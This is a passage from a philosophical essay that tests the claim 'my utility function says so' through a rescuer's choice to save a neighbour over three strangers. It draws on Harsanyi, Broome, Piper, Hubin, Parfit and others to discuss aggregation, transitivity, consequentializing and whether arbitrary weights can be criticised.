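- For each person, the ranking of gambles from worse to better for that person satisfies the same axioms.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Given these conditions, we can choose a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function uᵢ for each person i such that the overall value of an outcome x is

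V(x) = u₁(x) + u₂(x) + … + uₙ(x),

and one gamble is better overall than another when the expected value of V is higher. Harsanyi took this to be utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that he had shown only that overall good is a sum of something. He had given no reason to think that the something was well-being.

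To see how the two could differ, suppose that the flood destroys two homes, the town council has two relief plans, and we can measure how well each household will do on a scale from 0 to 100. Plan A leaves one household at 100 and the other at 0, while Plan B leaves both at 36. Both households are cautious about risk, and for each of them, getting 36 for sure is exactly as good as a 60% chance of 100 and a 40% chance of 0. If we give 0 a utility of 0 and 100 a utility of 10, then 36 has a utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

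| Plan | Well-being | Total | Utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 and 0 | 10 |
| B | 36 and 36 | 72 | 6 and 6 | 12 |

Plan A produces more well-being, but Plan B has the higher sum of utilities. A council that followed Harsanyi's sum would choose Plan B, and Sen and Weymark would say that this choice gave up some well-being.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by asking, in effect, where the 36 came from. Everyone can agree that 100 is better for a household than 36, and that 36 is better than 0. But the critics also need there to be facts about how far apart these levels of well-being are, independent of anything we learn from gambles. Greaves argues that before decision theory, when the early utilitarians spoke of happiness or welfare, there were several ways to put numbers on what they meant, and nothing in their usage picked out one. So Harsanyi could reasonably choose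 the numbers that come from gambles, and then ask whether utilitarianism is true on that understanding. Greaves calls the objection "a semantic storm in a teacup", though she is more tentative about what "well-being" actually meant.

The critics' argument in the example relies on our assumption that we could measure each household's well-being from 0 to 100. If gambles are the only way to fix the distances between levels of well-being, then 36 was the wrong number for a household six-tenths of the way from worst to best, and Plan B produces more well-being after all. Those who think we can fix the distances another way, for instance by how a household's year feels to its members, will side with Sen and Weymark.

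Neither verdict helps the rescuer, because the dispute is about distances on one person's scale, and she uses w to compare one person with another. Greaves deliberately sets such comparisons aside. The theorem lets us choose a utility function for each person, and multiplying one of these functions by 4 leaves that person's own ranking of gambles unchanged. Suppose survival adds 4 to the sum for the neighbour and 1 for each outsider. The rescuer's overall ranking then meets all three conditions. It satisfies the axioms, and anything that improves one person's chances without harming anyone else's makes things better overall. But rankings with w set to 1 or a tenth also meet the conditions.

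Harsanyi gets equal weights from a different argument, in which an observer ranks outcomes with an equal chance of being each member of society. An observer with an equal chance of being any of the four people in the water would survive with probability 3/4 if the rescuer goes to the three, and 1/4 if she goes to her neighbour. Harsanyi makes the chances equal because he thinks that the moral point of view gives everyone's interests equal weight. He assumes this as a moral premise and doesn't derive it from anybody's utility function.

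The theorem also doesn't show that what people prefer is what is good. Harsanyi and most of his commentators read its rankings as preferences. Greaves reads them as rankings of what is better, and notes that the two readings are equivalent if satisfying people's preferences is what is good for them. Even someone who believes that has to consult the preferences of all four people in the water. The rescuer's own preference about who should live doesn't become a ranking of what is better overall just because it satisfies the axioms.

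### Guiding, assessing and explaining

The rescuer would like her utility function to have guided her rowing, to explain the trip to the journalist, and to show the sister that she chose well. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argued in a 2009 book that no single version of decision theory can guide, assess and explain action. Lara Buchak's review of the book, also titled *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009), accepts most of his case but not his final step. As Buchak explains, he argues that the theory has to settle what utility is, when two outcomes count as different, and how preferences at different times bear on one another. He finds no set of answers that serves more than one of the three purposes.

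Suppose first that utility measures preference and that choice reveals preference. Decision theory then offers the rescuer some guidance, which is to keep her preferences consistent. But it gives no grounds for criticising what she does in a new situation, since her choice there would reveal another preference. It also can't explain what causes her choices.

Bermúdez also considers counting something as a preference only if a person's choices and statements both express it. If she rows to her neighbour while insisting that everyone counts equally, she has to choose which of the two to endorse. But to make that choice, she would first need a considered preference about which to endorse, and so on without end.

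If utility measures how good outcomes are, decision theory can assess what a person does in new situations. But according to Bermúdez, it can no longer guide or explain her actions, because she has no direct access to what is good. She acts on her beliefs about what is good, which may be wrong.

An experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows the trouble with telling outcomes apart most clearly. They asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. People tend to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600, but when the same options are described by how many die, they tend to prefer the gamble to losing 400 for certain. We can criticise these people if our theory treats the two descriptions as one outcome, but then the theory can't explain their choices. If it treats the descriptions as different outcomes, it can explain the choices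 but leaves us no obvious ground for criticism.

Broome proposed treating two outcomes as distinct only if the difference between them could rationally justify preferring one to the other. The rescuer then couldn't escape inconsistency by adding "on a Monday" to the outcome, as long as nobody could rationally care about the day. Bermúdez objects that we would already have to know which preferences are rational, which is part of what we wanted to learn from the theory.

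A similar conflict arises when a person's preferences change over time. Someone who wants to go to a bar without drinking may know that she will want to drink once she is there. She can stay at home, which overrides her later preference, or she can go and stick to her resolution. Bermúdez thinks we must treat her as one agent over time to assess and explain what she does. But when she decides what to do at the bar, only the preferences she has by then can motivate her.

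He concludes that decision theory can't serve any of the three purposes, since none can stand alone. In particular, he argues that we can use the theory to assess people only because it guides them. On his view, we should bring our preferences into line with its axioms because we deliberate from those preferences, so a theory that couldn't guide deliberation would give us no grounds for criticising it.

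Buchak finds this puzzling, because his own earlier arguments relied on assessors using information that the agent doesn't have. If assessment can draw on facts about what is good that the agent can't use in deliberating, its authority can't come entirely from its role in guiding the agent. She thinks it more plausible that a theory can assess people without guiding them, which leaves open using different versions of the theory for different purposes. She suggests that anyone who wants to keep guidance and assessment together could instead judge agents only by what they do with the facts available to them. That criticism would be weaker and more relative to the agent.

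The rescuer can use Buchak's more permissive view, but only if she keeps to one interpretation of her utility function at a time. If the function only records her choices, she can be sure that some function fits them. If it measures her desires, she can use it to explain the trip, but she might be wrong about it. If she wants it to show the sister that the trip was right, it has to measure how good the outcomes were, and the sister is entitled to ask how the rescuer knows that.

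## The argument that the appeal is empty, premise by premise

The sister suspects that the rescuer has offered nothing in the trip's favour. She could spell out her suspicion as an argument:

1. For any act, some utility function favours it and another favours its opposite.
2. Something that is equally available for an act and for its opposite supports neither.
3. So the fact that an act maximises some utility function does not justify it.
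4. By saying "my utility function says so", the rescuer adds only that the function is hers, and what it values.
5. That the function is hers does not justify the act.
6. So any justification has to come from what the function values.

Step 1 is the easiest to defend, because the trivial function can assign its 1 to either trip. Even the rescuer's own formula would favour the three if w were below 3.

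### Recasting moral theories

Moral philosophers have worried about a similar trick. Consequentialists hold that an act is right if and only if its outcome is the best available. A critic might object that a judge who convicts an innocent man to prevent a riot acts wrongly, even if the conviction has the best consequences. The consequentialist can reply that an unjust conviction is itself a very bad consequence, so the outcome wasn't the best. James Dreier gave a general recipe for such replies, which is to count whatever matters morally on a rival theory among the consequences. If the rival theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad outcome. If the prohibition is absolute, no amount of other good can make up for a broken promise.

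In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) asks whether the recipe works for every theory. If it did, "an act is right if and only if it maximises the good" would be no more informative than "an act is right if and only if it is right".

In Brown's model, an agent i chooses from a finite set A of possible worlds, one for each act open to her. A moral theory picks out the set Rᵢ(A) of worlds that she may permissibly bring about. The theory is consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of worlds always has the permissible ones, and only those, at the top. Brown proves that a theory passes this test exactly when it meets three conditions:

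- Agent neutrality: Rᵢ(A) = Rⱼ(A) for any agents i and j. The same options are permissible whoever faces them.
- No moral dilemmas: Rᵢ(A) is never empty. Something is always permissible.
- Dominance: if A and B both contain x and y, and x is in Rᵢ(A) but y is not, then y is not in Rᵢ(B). Once y is wrong alongside a permissible x, y is wrong wherever x is available.

A theory with a single ranking meets these conditions. The proof in the other direction builds the ranking from choices between two worlds, counting y as at least as good as x if y is permissible when only those two are available. The ranking has to be transitive. Suppose it isn't, so that y is at least as good as x, and z is at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x. Then z is wrong in a choice between x and z, and by dominance it is also wrong when all three are available. If y were permissible among the three,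 dominance would make z wrong in a choice between y and z, which it isn't. So y is wrong among the three, and by the same reasoning so is x. Nothing is then permissible, so the theory contains a moral dilemma after all. Dominance also ensures that the ranking matches what the theory permits in larger sets of options, and agent neutrality extends the ranking to everyone.

Some familiar theories fail these conditions. Suppose everyone ought to put her own town first, and the three outsiders come from a town with a rescuer of its own. Given the same two outcomes, our rescuer ought to save her neighbour and the other rescuer ought to save the three. No single ranking can put each outcome above the other. Brown's example is the view that you must not violate anyone's rights yourself, even to stop someone else from violating more. A theory that forbids every violation of rights, but admits that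 people sometimes can't avoid one, also fails because it contains moral dilemmas.

Theories that ask only for a good enough result violate dominance. Brown imagines one that permits any option with at least 80% as much well-being as every alternative. If the options produce 80, 100 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so the option that produces 80 is wrong and the one that produces 100 is permissible. If they produce 60, 80 and 100, the cut-off is 80, so the option that produces 80 is permissible even though the one that produces 100 is still available.

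One could try to accommodate the rule about putting one's own town first by letting an outcome's goodness vary from person to person. Brown answers that too many rankings would then fit the rule. The rule does not settle how an outcome's goodness relative to one rescuer compares with its goodness relative to the other, so there is no single thing that everyone ought to maximise.

Brown's proof doesn't undermine step 1, because it tests a theory across every choice anyone might face, whereas some ranking can always put any single act on top. The limits also depend on the same world appearing in more than one choice, which Brown concedes is unrealistic. If we counted only choices people could really face, there might be no world that two people could both choose, and agent neutrality would rule out nothing. The rescuer exploited the same gap when she included the day of the week in her outcomes.

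Brown thinks it is good news for consequentialism that the theory rules something out, but this does little to help the sister. Consequentialism excludes the rule that everyone should put her own town first, but it allows the rule that everyone should put the rescuer's town first. It also allows "maximise w × (red-haired people saved) + (others saved)", for any value of w.

### The function she actually has

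The rescuer can object that she said her own function favours her trip, not just that some function does. Step 1 is about functions someone could have, and it isn't obvious why those should matter to a person citing the one she has.

Evidence works in a similar way. Suppose a coroner wants to know whether the three were already dead when the rescuer left the dock at ten. One possible radio log would show their calls stopping at nine, and another would show them still calling at half past ten. It is still worth producing the actual log, even though a possible log could support either answer.

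"Available" in step 2 can mean that someone could have had the thing, or that this speaker can truthfully cite it. Logs of both kinds are available only in the first sense, and so are utility functions of both kinds. If the rescuer's w really is 4, she can't truthfully cite a function that favours the three. So steps 1 to 3 show that the mere existence of a favourable function is no defence, which she can accept because she never offered it as one.

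This keeps her appeal from being trivial, but she still has to say what her function is evidence of. The log is evidence about whether the three were dead, because dead people don't make radio calls. Her w is evidence about whether she preferred to save her neighbour, and nobody doubts that she did. For it to be evidence about whether the trip was justified, valuing something would have to be connected to being justified in pursuing it. According to step 5, it isn't, at least if valuing is all she has to go on, so the dispute is now about that step.

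Logs and utility functions also differ when two people produce conflicting ones. If a lighthouse keeper's log records the three calling at half past ten, and this conflicts with the rescuer's log, the coroner has to decide which to trust, since they can't both be right. But if the colleague who would have fetched the three has a w of 1, both rescuers can be telling the truth about their functions, and the coroner doesn't have to choose between them. So if the rescuer's function justifies her trip, the colleague's would have justified the opposite trip just as well. This isn't a contradiction as long as the justification is relative to the person who has the function, but it gives the sister, who has her own function, less reason to care about the rescuer's defence.

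### Commands that fit whatever happens

The comparison with a log also assumes that the rescuer had her function before anyone asked about the trip. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, shows what goes wrong otherwise with the king in Saint-Exupéry's *The Little Prince*, who can't bear disobedience. The king forbids the little prince to yawn, but the prince can't help it, so the king orders him to yawn. When the prince is then too frightened to yawn, the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. When the prince asks for a sunset, the king checks an almanac and promises to command one that evening, at the time it is due. Nobody disobeys this king, but he has no real authority, because he fits his commands to what will happen anyway.

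Perfect obedience is not in itself the fault, because a rule can guide someone who never breaks it. Hubin imagines a participant in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments who refuses to give someone an electric shock because he follows a rule against harming innocent people. The shocks were fake, so he couldn't have harmed anyone by giving them, but the rule still guided him. In the same way, the rescuer may have followed her w on every trip and still have been guided by it. Whether it did guide her depends on what she would have said if she had gone to the three. If she would then have announced a w of 2, she is behaving like the king.

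She can't avoid this if utilities merely record choices. Amartya Sen observed that if your choices define your utility, you can hardly fail to maximise it unless you are inconsistent. Hubin thinks you can't fail even then. His example is Arnold, who pays a dollar to enter the Jacuzzi at a spa, then a dollar each for the sauna, the swimming pool and the Jacuzzi again. Arnold has a pleasant evening, but his behaviour alone doesn't distinguish him from someone with circular preferences who has paid to end up where he started.

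Hubin blames this definition of preference, not the idea that people have reasons to pursue their ends. In his example, Amelia keeps making remarks that start quarrels with her mother, though she wants the quarrels to stop. Her ends are distinct from her conduct, so they can count against it. If the rescuer's w is likewise a fact about what she cares about, she could have panicked and rowed to the wrong people by her own standards, so her claim that she didn't is informative.

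### Piper's dilemma

Under step 4, the rescuer can add only that the function is hers and what it values. She may think she has also shown that she acted rationally, because rational people maximise their utility. Piper (2013) argues in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* that this principle is either vacuous or describes one of the ends a person might have.

The principle that people maximise utility is vacuous if there is no limit on what final ends people can have, because, as Piper argues, we can then explain whatever someone does by supposing that they wanted to do it. The economist D. M. Winch, whom Piper quotes, accepted this openly. He wrote that consumers maximise utility and that utility is whatever consumers try to maximise, a truism that "cannot be false".

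In Piper's example, Reginald is a mole in a local government office, instructed to obstruct its work as much as possible. He buries the staff in useless forms, which he gets approved by persuading his superiors that they need more paperwork. So he is efficient at making the office inefficient. If succeeding at whatever you intend counts as efficiency, then everyone who acts deliberately and succeeds is efficient, and calling them efficient adds no further information about them.

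Another of her characters, Sylvester, decides that he would be happier as a rich dentist than as a poet, and ranks dentistry above poetry. He then neglects his practice to write poems and publish a little magazine, and regrets the money he isn't making. A defender of the principle could say that Sylvester must have changed his priorities. Piper replies that if we infer new priorities from every lapse, no action could go against anyone's priorities. The defender could also say that writing poetry isn't really an action of his, but that is hard to believe when he is also running a magazine. Piper thinks that Sylvester may be acting rationally without maximising utility, because poetry can matter to him in a way that his ranking doesn't capture. If the defender insists that he maximised utility after all, because poetry evidently mattered more to him, the principle becomes vacuous again.

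Similarly, suppose a rescuer has resolved, after long thought, to count everyone equally. On the night of the flood she goes to her neighbour anyway and is ashamed. A friend tells her that her w must have been above 3 all along. The friend means to be kind, but if whatever the rescuer does shows what her standards are, she cannot fall short of them, and so she cannot live up to them either.

The other side of the dilemma treats maximising utility as one of a person's actual aims. She can then weigh it against other aims, such as honesty, and sometimes put them first. Piper argues that it can't be both an aim that everyone always has and one that always takes priority. To rank it above other aims, you would have to compare what you would lose by giving up each one. That assumes you could give up maximising utility, which nobody could do if everyone always has that aim. This argument is less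 convincing than the case of Sylvester, because people can compare the importance of things they could never do without. Many decision theorists would also deny that maximising is an aim. For them, it describes how someone with orderly preferences pursues her aims.

If maximising utility isn't an aim, the rescuer's claim that "it maximised my utility" gives no reason beyond "I cared more about him". If it is an aim, she has to explain why pursuing it was worth three lives.

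According to Piper, giving "utility" a more definite meaning doesn't remove the dilemma. If it means happiness, the principle can be false, but it no longer covers everything people rationally do, as Sylvester shows. Piper thinks the principle becomes empty again if someone answers that people who make themselves miserable are satisfying an unconscious desire, because everything they do then counts as a means to some end.

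She doesn't object to using the model for investments or insurance, but she claims that it needs some restriction on which ends count. She expects support from anyone who thinks a utility maximiser shouldn't be free to buy body parts from the poor at 50 cents and sell them to the rich for $50,000. She doesn't say which ends to exclude, but any such restriction would have to come from a view about what is worth pursuing, since the instruction to maximise applies to organ dealing just as it does to anything else.

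### Whether it matters that the function is hers

Step 5 is false as a universal claim. If a friend asks the rescuer why she ordered the fish, "I like fish" is a complete answer, because nobody else had any claim on what she ate. The three people in the water, however, had an interest in where she took the boat. Step 5 is more plausible if it says only that her having the function doesn't justify her act to the people it harmed.

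Whether the function gives the rescuer herself a justification for the trip is more controversial. On the Humean view, what she values gives her reasons to act. Hubin defends a version of that view, but he doesn't think such reasons amount to an endorsement of the act. He says he would urge people whose fundamental values are those of the Nazi party to act against the reasons those values give them. A Humean can therefore reject step 5 as a claim about what the rescuer has reason to do, and still agree with the sister that the rescuer has told her nothing in favour of the trip.

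Step 6 follows only if the rescuer can cite nothing except what the function values and the fact that it is hers. But Perplexed also cited the noble genealogy of the instinct behind the discount, and the rescuer might say that she promised the town to put its people first when it bought her the boat. Her promise is separate from both the function's content and her ownership of it. It is an independent defence of the weight, meaning a reason for it other than the fact that someone's utility function includes it. Step 6 should therefore be that any justification has to come from what the function values or from something else that supports valuing it.

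Two uses of "my" are also easy to confuse. "He is my neighbour" describes a relationship between two people, which may matter morally, while "It is my utility function" describes one between the rescuer and a formula. A parent who says "she's my daughter" is making the first kind of claim, and it would be uncharitable to interpret it as the second.

### Facts and weights

Some disputes about a function's content are factual. In a LessWrong exchange about whether claimed differences between races could justify discrimination, one commenter said that this was a moral question and that no claim about the differences could settle it. Another replied that, whichever utility function you favour, whether discrimination would raise utility is at least in principle a question of fact. The first commenter agreed, but pointed out that choosing the utility function is a moral question.

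Suppose the rescue service is deciding whether to answer calls from townspeople first or to take all calls in order. A statistician works out how many people each policy would save in a year:

| Policy | Townspeople | Others | Utility if w = 4 | Utility if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Townspeople first | 12 | 20 | 68 | 32 |
| Calls in order | 9 | 30 | 66 | 39 |

Putting townspeople first scores higher whenever w is above 3⅓. The statistician can establish that threshold and every number in the table, but the service still won't know which policy to adopt. If its director says the figures support putting townspeople first, she has assumed a w above 3⅓ without saying so.

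Facts can still bear on the weight itself. If the director defends a high w by saying that townspeople pay for the boat, someone can check the accounts. If outsiders turn out to have paid for most of it, that defence fails, though she could look for another. But the accounts can't show whether people who pay for a boat should get priority in it.

### Where a defence can stop

The rescuer has one more reply. Suppose she defends the content of her function, as the sister asks, by saying that neighbours should come first because they depend on one another. When the sister asks why that matters, the rescuer says that people's lives go better when they have someone to rely on. When the sister asks why it matters how people's lives go, the rescuer can say only that it does, or that she values it. If "I value it" was empty as an opening answer, it is surely still empty here. The sister would end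 up in the same position if she had to defend her view that three lives matter more than one.

Philosophers have used a similar regress against the Humean view. Hubin sets it out as a conflict between three claims: practical reason endorses things only as means to an agent's ends, ends can't pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends themselves, and ultimate ends are beyond rational evaluation. Together these imply that practical reason endorses nothing. Critics such as Christine Korsgaard conclude that the Humean needs a further principle, that people ought to pursue their ends, and that this principle can't come from anyone's ends.

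Hubin answers with an analogy from law. A statute is valid because legislators made it under a more basic law, but this chain of laws can't go on for ever. Hans Kelsen thought that the most basic norm had to be valid too, and said that lawyers presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart argued instead that people in a society accept the basic rule of its legal system, which is neither valid nor invalid, and that other laws are valid in relation to it. He compared Kelsen's presupposition to assuming that the standard metre bar in Paris is correct. For Hubin, ultimate ends are likewise plain facts about a person, neither rational nor irrational in themselves, and an act is rationally advisable for her if it stands in the right relation to them.

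This stops the regress, but it has a drawback that Hubin openly accepts. Someone can recognise that he has a legal reason to do something and correctly think it doesn't matter at all to what he should do. Likewise, the sister can agree that the trip was advisable relative to the rescuer's ends, just as she can agree that something is legal in a country whose laws she deplores.

The sister can also admit that every defence stops somewhere, because where it stops matters. The rescuer may have no further defence of "People's lives go better when they have someone to rely on", but that claim is about something other than her weights. Someone with a w of 1 could accept it and reconsider. It could also count against the rescuer, for instance if the three came from a place with no boat and had nobody else to rely on that night. "I count my neighbours four times as much" is a stopping point too,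 and since it covers more than one night, it does more than repeat that she went to her neighbour. But the sister disputes that neighbours should count for so much more, and the rescuer has only restated her own side of that dispute as a fact about herself.

The reason given at a stopping point may still be a bad one. If the rescuer had favoured red-haired people because red hair is rare, the sister could reply that a man's hair colour makes no difference to what he loses by drowning. She could not reply this way if the rescuer cited only a w of 4, because there would be no stated reason for her to assess.

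## How far consistency can criticise a ranking of people

The rescuer has one more defence of her w of 4. Other people change their minds or favour whoever shouts loudest, but she could start applying the same weight to every call. If consistency is the only standard for a person's preferences, she would then meet it, and the sister could not call her unreasonable.

Hume gave this thought its best-known expression in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, where he wrote that it is "not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world" to a scratch on his finger. Nor, he added, would it be contrary to reason to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest unease. The first preference gives strangers almost no weight, and the second puts a stranger's mild discomfort above everything Hume has. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that Hume allowed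 one exception, for desires that rest on a false supposition. If the rescuer had left the three because she wrongly believed that they were wearing life jackets, Hume could have criticised her, though strictly speaking only for the belief.

John Broome divides Hume's followers into two camps in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Extreme Humeans say that no preference is irrational. Moderate Humeans agree about each preference on its own, but think that a person can't rationally hold certain preferences together. Some of these combinations involve means and ends. If the rescuer wants above all to reach her neighbour, knows that only the north channel leads to him, and doesn't otherwise care which channel she takes, she would be irrational to prefer the south channel. Other combinations break the consistency requirements of decision theory, such as transitivity.

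Broome argues that the moderate view is an unstable combination of two features that appeal to someone in the rescuer's position. Under it, she has a standard she could fail, so passing it seems to be worth something, and no one else can tell her whom to care about.

### Maurice's holidays

Broome gives the example of Maurice, who is offered two options at a time. He chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home, so his preferences form a cycle.

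Maurice has an explanation. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, has him say that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he had just turned down a mountain, while turning down Rome carries no such shame. "Home" therefore covers two outcomes, and Maurice ranks the four like this, from best to worst:

1. home, having turned down Rome
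2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

The explanation removes the cycle, and most people will find it sensible. But Maurice could have said something similar about any choices. Three options make three pairs, and he can choose either option in each pair, which gives eight possible patterns of choice. Transitivity rules out two of them, the cycles in each direction. If he may describe each option he chooses together with the one he rejected, there are six outcomes instead of three, and each appears in only one of the choices, so all eight patterns are transitive. Broome calls this the emptiness problem, because transitivity then places no limit on what anyone chooses.

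Strictly, transitivity requires nothing of what Broome calls practical preferences, the ones that a choice could express. Maurice can never choose between staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down a mountain trip, because the two options belong to different invitations. He might still have a preference between them, and transitivity could apply to it, but that wouldn't let a moderate Humean criticise what people do, as they wanted to.

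The rescuer did the same thing when she removed the loop in her preferences by counting the day of the week as part of each outcome. Her superior will want to reject that move while still allowing Maurice to count cowardice as part of an outcome.

### Broome's two remedies

One of Broome's two formulations is the principle that Bermúdez objected to, which treats two outcomes as different only if the difference could make it rational to prefer one to the other. The day on which a rescue happens couldn't make such a preference rational, so her preferences form a loop again.

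The other is a rational requirement of indifference. She may divide outcomes as finely as she likes, but she must be indifferent between any two that don't differ in a way that makes a preference rational. So she must be indifferent between saving two townspeople on Monday and saving two on Wednesday, and likewise for the other trips. She prefers saving two townspeople to saving eight others, saving eight others to saving three townspeople, and saving three townspeople to saving two on a different day. Since she must be indifferent between the first and last of these outcomes, her preferences again form a cycle.

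Under either remedy, some preferences can violate transitivity, but Bermúdez's complaint applies to both, because someone must first decide which differences are worth caring about. The superior has to judge that the day of the week isn't worth caring about. Anyone assessing Maurice has to judge whether looking like a coward is worth caring about, and Broome doesn't commit himself on that. A Humean can't treat these judgements as requirements of reason, because she holds that people may prefer anything to anything as long as the rest of their preferences are consistent with it. Broome concludes that she must either become an extreme Humean or stop being a Humean.

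His argument is awkward for a rescuer who hoped to rely on consistency alone. Once her superior has said that Mondays are no reason to prefer one rescue to another, the sister can say the same about red hair. If hair colour can't make it rational to have a preference between saving one red-haired person and saving one dark-haired person, everything else being equal, the requirement of indifference applies directly to these outcomes, and a rescuer who weights red-haired people must set w at 1. Whether it also applies to saving a neighbour and saving an outsider depends on whether being a neighbour is a difference worth caring about, which is what the rescuer and the sister disagree about. So the remedies might condemn the rescuer's ranking, but only by relying on a judgement about neighbours that transitivity doesn't supply.

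### Asking Maurice what he cares about

James Dreier tries to rescue the moderate Humean in *Rational preference* (1996). He thinks that Broome's remedies are too strict and that Maurice's own preferences can settle whether the redescription is fair. On his view, we should ask Maurice to compare staying at home having turned down Rome with going mountaineering. Maurice could never be offered that choice, but he can have a preference about it. If he would rather be at home, he ranks one way of staying at home above mountaineering and the other below it, so he does care what he has turned down. If he never noticed the cycle, or noticed it and didn't care, his preferences are irrational.

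The superior could, for example, ask the rescuer whether she would rather two townspeople were safe because of a Monday rescue than because of a Wednesday one. The question will probably baffle her, and he can then conclude that she added the day to make her choices look consistent.

Mamou objects that Dreier's test fails some sensible people and passes others for the wrong reason. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for different reasons. She prefers the mountains to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to the mountains because she loves Rome even more. But she prefers home to Rome, because her country and Italy are old rivals and going there when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. This doesn't suggest that she would rather be at home, having turned down Rome, than be skiing. She therefore fails the test that Maurice passes, although her choices make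 as much sense as his. Alanis is like Mauricette except that she has that extra preference. She passes, but the preference has little to do with why her choices are circular. Dreier could require more comparisons, until one of them captured what each person cares about, but Mamou thinks it implausible to expect people to work through so many impossible choices before they can count as rational.

More comparisons wouldn't help the superior with a stranger kind of rescuer, who answers yes to the question about Mondays. She has always thought Monday rescues are finer, and would give up a townsperson for one. Dreier's test catches people who invent a concern after the event. It can't rule out a sincere concern, however odd, without undermining the Humean view it is meant to protect.

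Mamou's own defence of the moderate Humean is that Broome expects decision theory to settle how a decision should be described, which has to be done before the theory is applied. When a textbook lists only sums of money as the outcomes of bets on the colour of a ball, the assumption is that the gambler cares about the money and not about the colours. Every description of a decision relies on a similar assumption, that it includes everything the agent cares about that bears on the choice. Maurice is irrational if "home, Rome, mountaineering" is a full description in that sense, but not if the longer list is the full one. He can't claim that both are full, and once either is adopted, transitivity does constrain him. Mamou would leave the choice between descriptions to a separate theory of representation, which nobody has yet worked out, and he admits that an argument against Hume might still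 succeed there.

This answers the charge that transitivity is empty, at least for an agent whose description someone has already fixed. But the rescuer's superior was arguing about which description to use. If the right one is whatever captures the rescuer's concerns, the two of them must again ask what she cares about, and a rescuer who cares about Mondays can't be faulted for inconsistency.

### Ends that no means could serve

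In *Rational choice*, Arif Ahmed asks whether some sets of ends are faulty because no means could serve them. He counts someone's choices as rational if, whatever series of decisions she faces, they lead her to an outcome she would have accepted if she had chosen directly from everything available at the start. Suppose you want exactly one glass of wine at a party, but whenever you have a choice between two amounts, you take the larger. The host will offer you a glass and then, if you accept it, another. You will go home having drunk none or two. You can see what is wrong with that without anyone else's views about wine. Ahmed chose his definition so that a person accused of irrationality would find the charge convincing.

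The rescuer's loop can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that with all three trips open to her, she would accept only the trip to the eight outsiders. But the river forks, and she has to choose a channel first. The north channel lets her reach either the two townspeople or the eight outsiders, and the south channel lets her reach either the same two townspeople or the group of three. Given her preferences between pairs, she will save the two if she goes north and the three if she goes south. So whichever channel she chooses, her own preferences keep her from making the only trip she would accept if all three were open.

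If she would instead be content with either the eight outsiders or the three townspeople when all three trips are available, she can go south, save the three, and have nothing to regret. Her preferences between pairs still form a cycle, but Ahmed sees nothing wrong with them. He therefore denies that rationality requires transitivity, though nearly everyone else who writes about it disagrees.

The usual argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. Alice prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and she has A. On three successive mornings, a trader charges her one cent to swap what she has for something she prefers. She swaps A for C, C for B, and B for A, and ends up with what she started with, less three cents. Ahmed replies that this should bother Alice only if she would have turned down "A, less three cents" when choosing from all the possible outcomes at once, because only then have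 her choices served her badly by her own standards.

Ahmed fairly describes his constraints on ends as "weak but non-vacuous". They rule out the rescuer who would accept only the eight. But anyone who always picks the outcome with the highest number in a fixed utility function will pass, because some route leads to the highest number on the whole list and she can take it. A rescuer can therefore pass with a w of 4, a w of a tenth, or a preference for red-haired people. His test also starts from an existing list of outcomes, so it can't determine whether the rescuer should put the day on it.

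### Tuesdays and miles

A coastguard dispatcher might discount foreigners only on Tuesdays, counting each as a quarter of a compatriot. If he can save either one compatriot or three foreigners, he sends the boat to the compatriot on Tuesday (1 against 0.75) and to the foreigners on Wednesday, when everyone counts as 1. As with the rescuer's loop, his choices are consistent only if the day is part of the outcome. His concern with the day is real, since he has felt this way about Tuesdays for years. Dreier has to accept his choices as consistent, Mamou's full description of them would include the day of the week, and Ahmed could not argue him out of them. Broome's remedies do rule them out, but only by relying on the judgement that a foreigner's life is not worth less on a Tuesday.

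Parfit thinks we can make that judgement, and he gives his own example involving Tuesdays. A man cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows which will hurt more, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. Parfit calls this pattern of concern irrational, by which he means open to rational criticism. The man prefers the worse of two pains, and the fact that it will fall on a Tuesday "is no reason" to prefer it.

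Because nobody is like this, Parfit adds cases that come closer to real people. Many of us care less about pain the further off it is. Parfit imagines a man who does this in one step, caring equally about everything in the next year and half as much about everything after it. This man would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months (which he counts as one and a half) over two weeks in 11 months. Parfit says that caring less about pain because it is further away may be defensible, but he finds it hard to believe that a week's delay could halve a pain's importance just because it moves the pain past the 12-month line.

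Parfit's example about other people works in the same way. The Within-a-Mile Altruist cares greatly about everyone who lives less than a mile from his home and very little about anyone further off. If there is a flood, he gives generously to victims inside the mile but nothing to those a mile and a quarter away. People beyond the mile matter less to him; he isn't just using it as a sensible limit on his donations, as someone with a small budget might. Parfit contrasts him with people who care more about their own community, whom he doesn't consider irrational. The altruist's fault is that he cares less about people because of a property that is "purely positional" and that draws an arbitrary line.

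This helps the rescuer somewhat, since she favours a community and not a radius. How much it helps depends on how she draws the community's boundary. If the town boundary runs down the middle of a road, and she counts a man on one side as 4 and the man opposite as 1, her ranking looks much like the altruist's. She could reply that she cares about a shared life, which the boundary only roughly marks. But then the man across the road, who drinks in the same pub, should count for nearly as much as the man on her side. Perplexed's discount for remoteness grows gradually as ties weaken, so it handles this case better than a single w for everyone in town.

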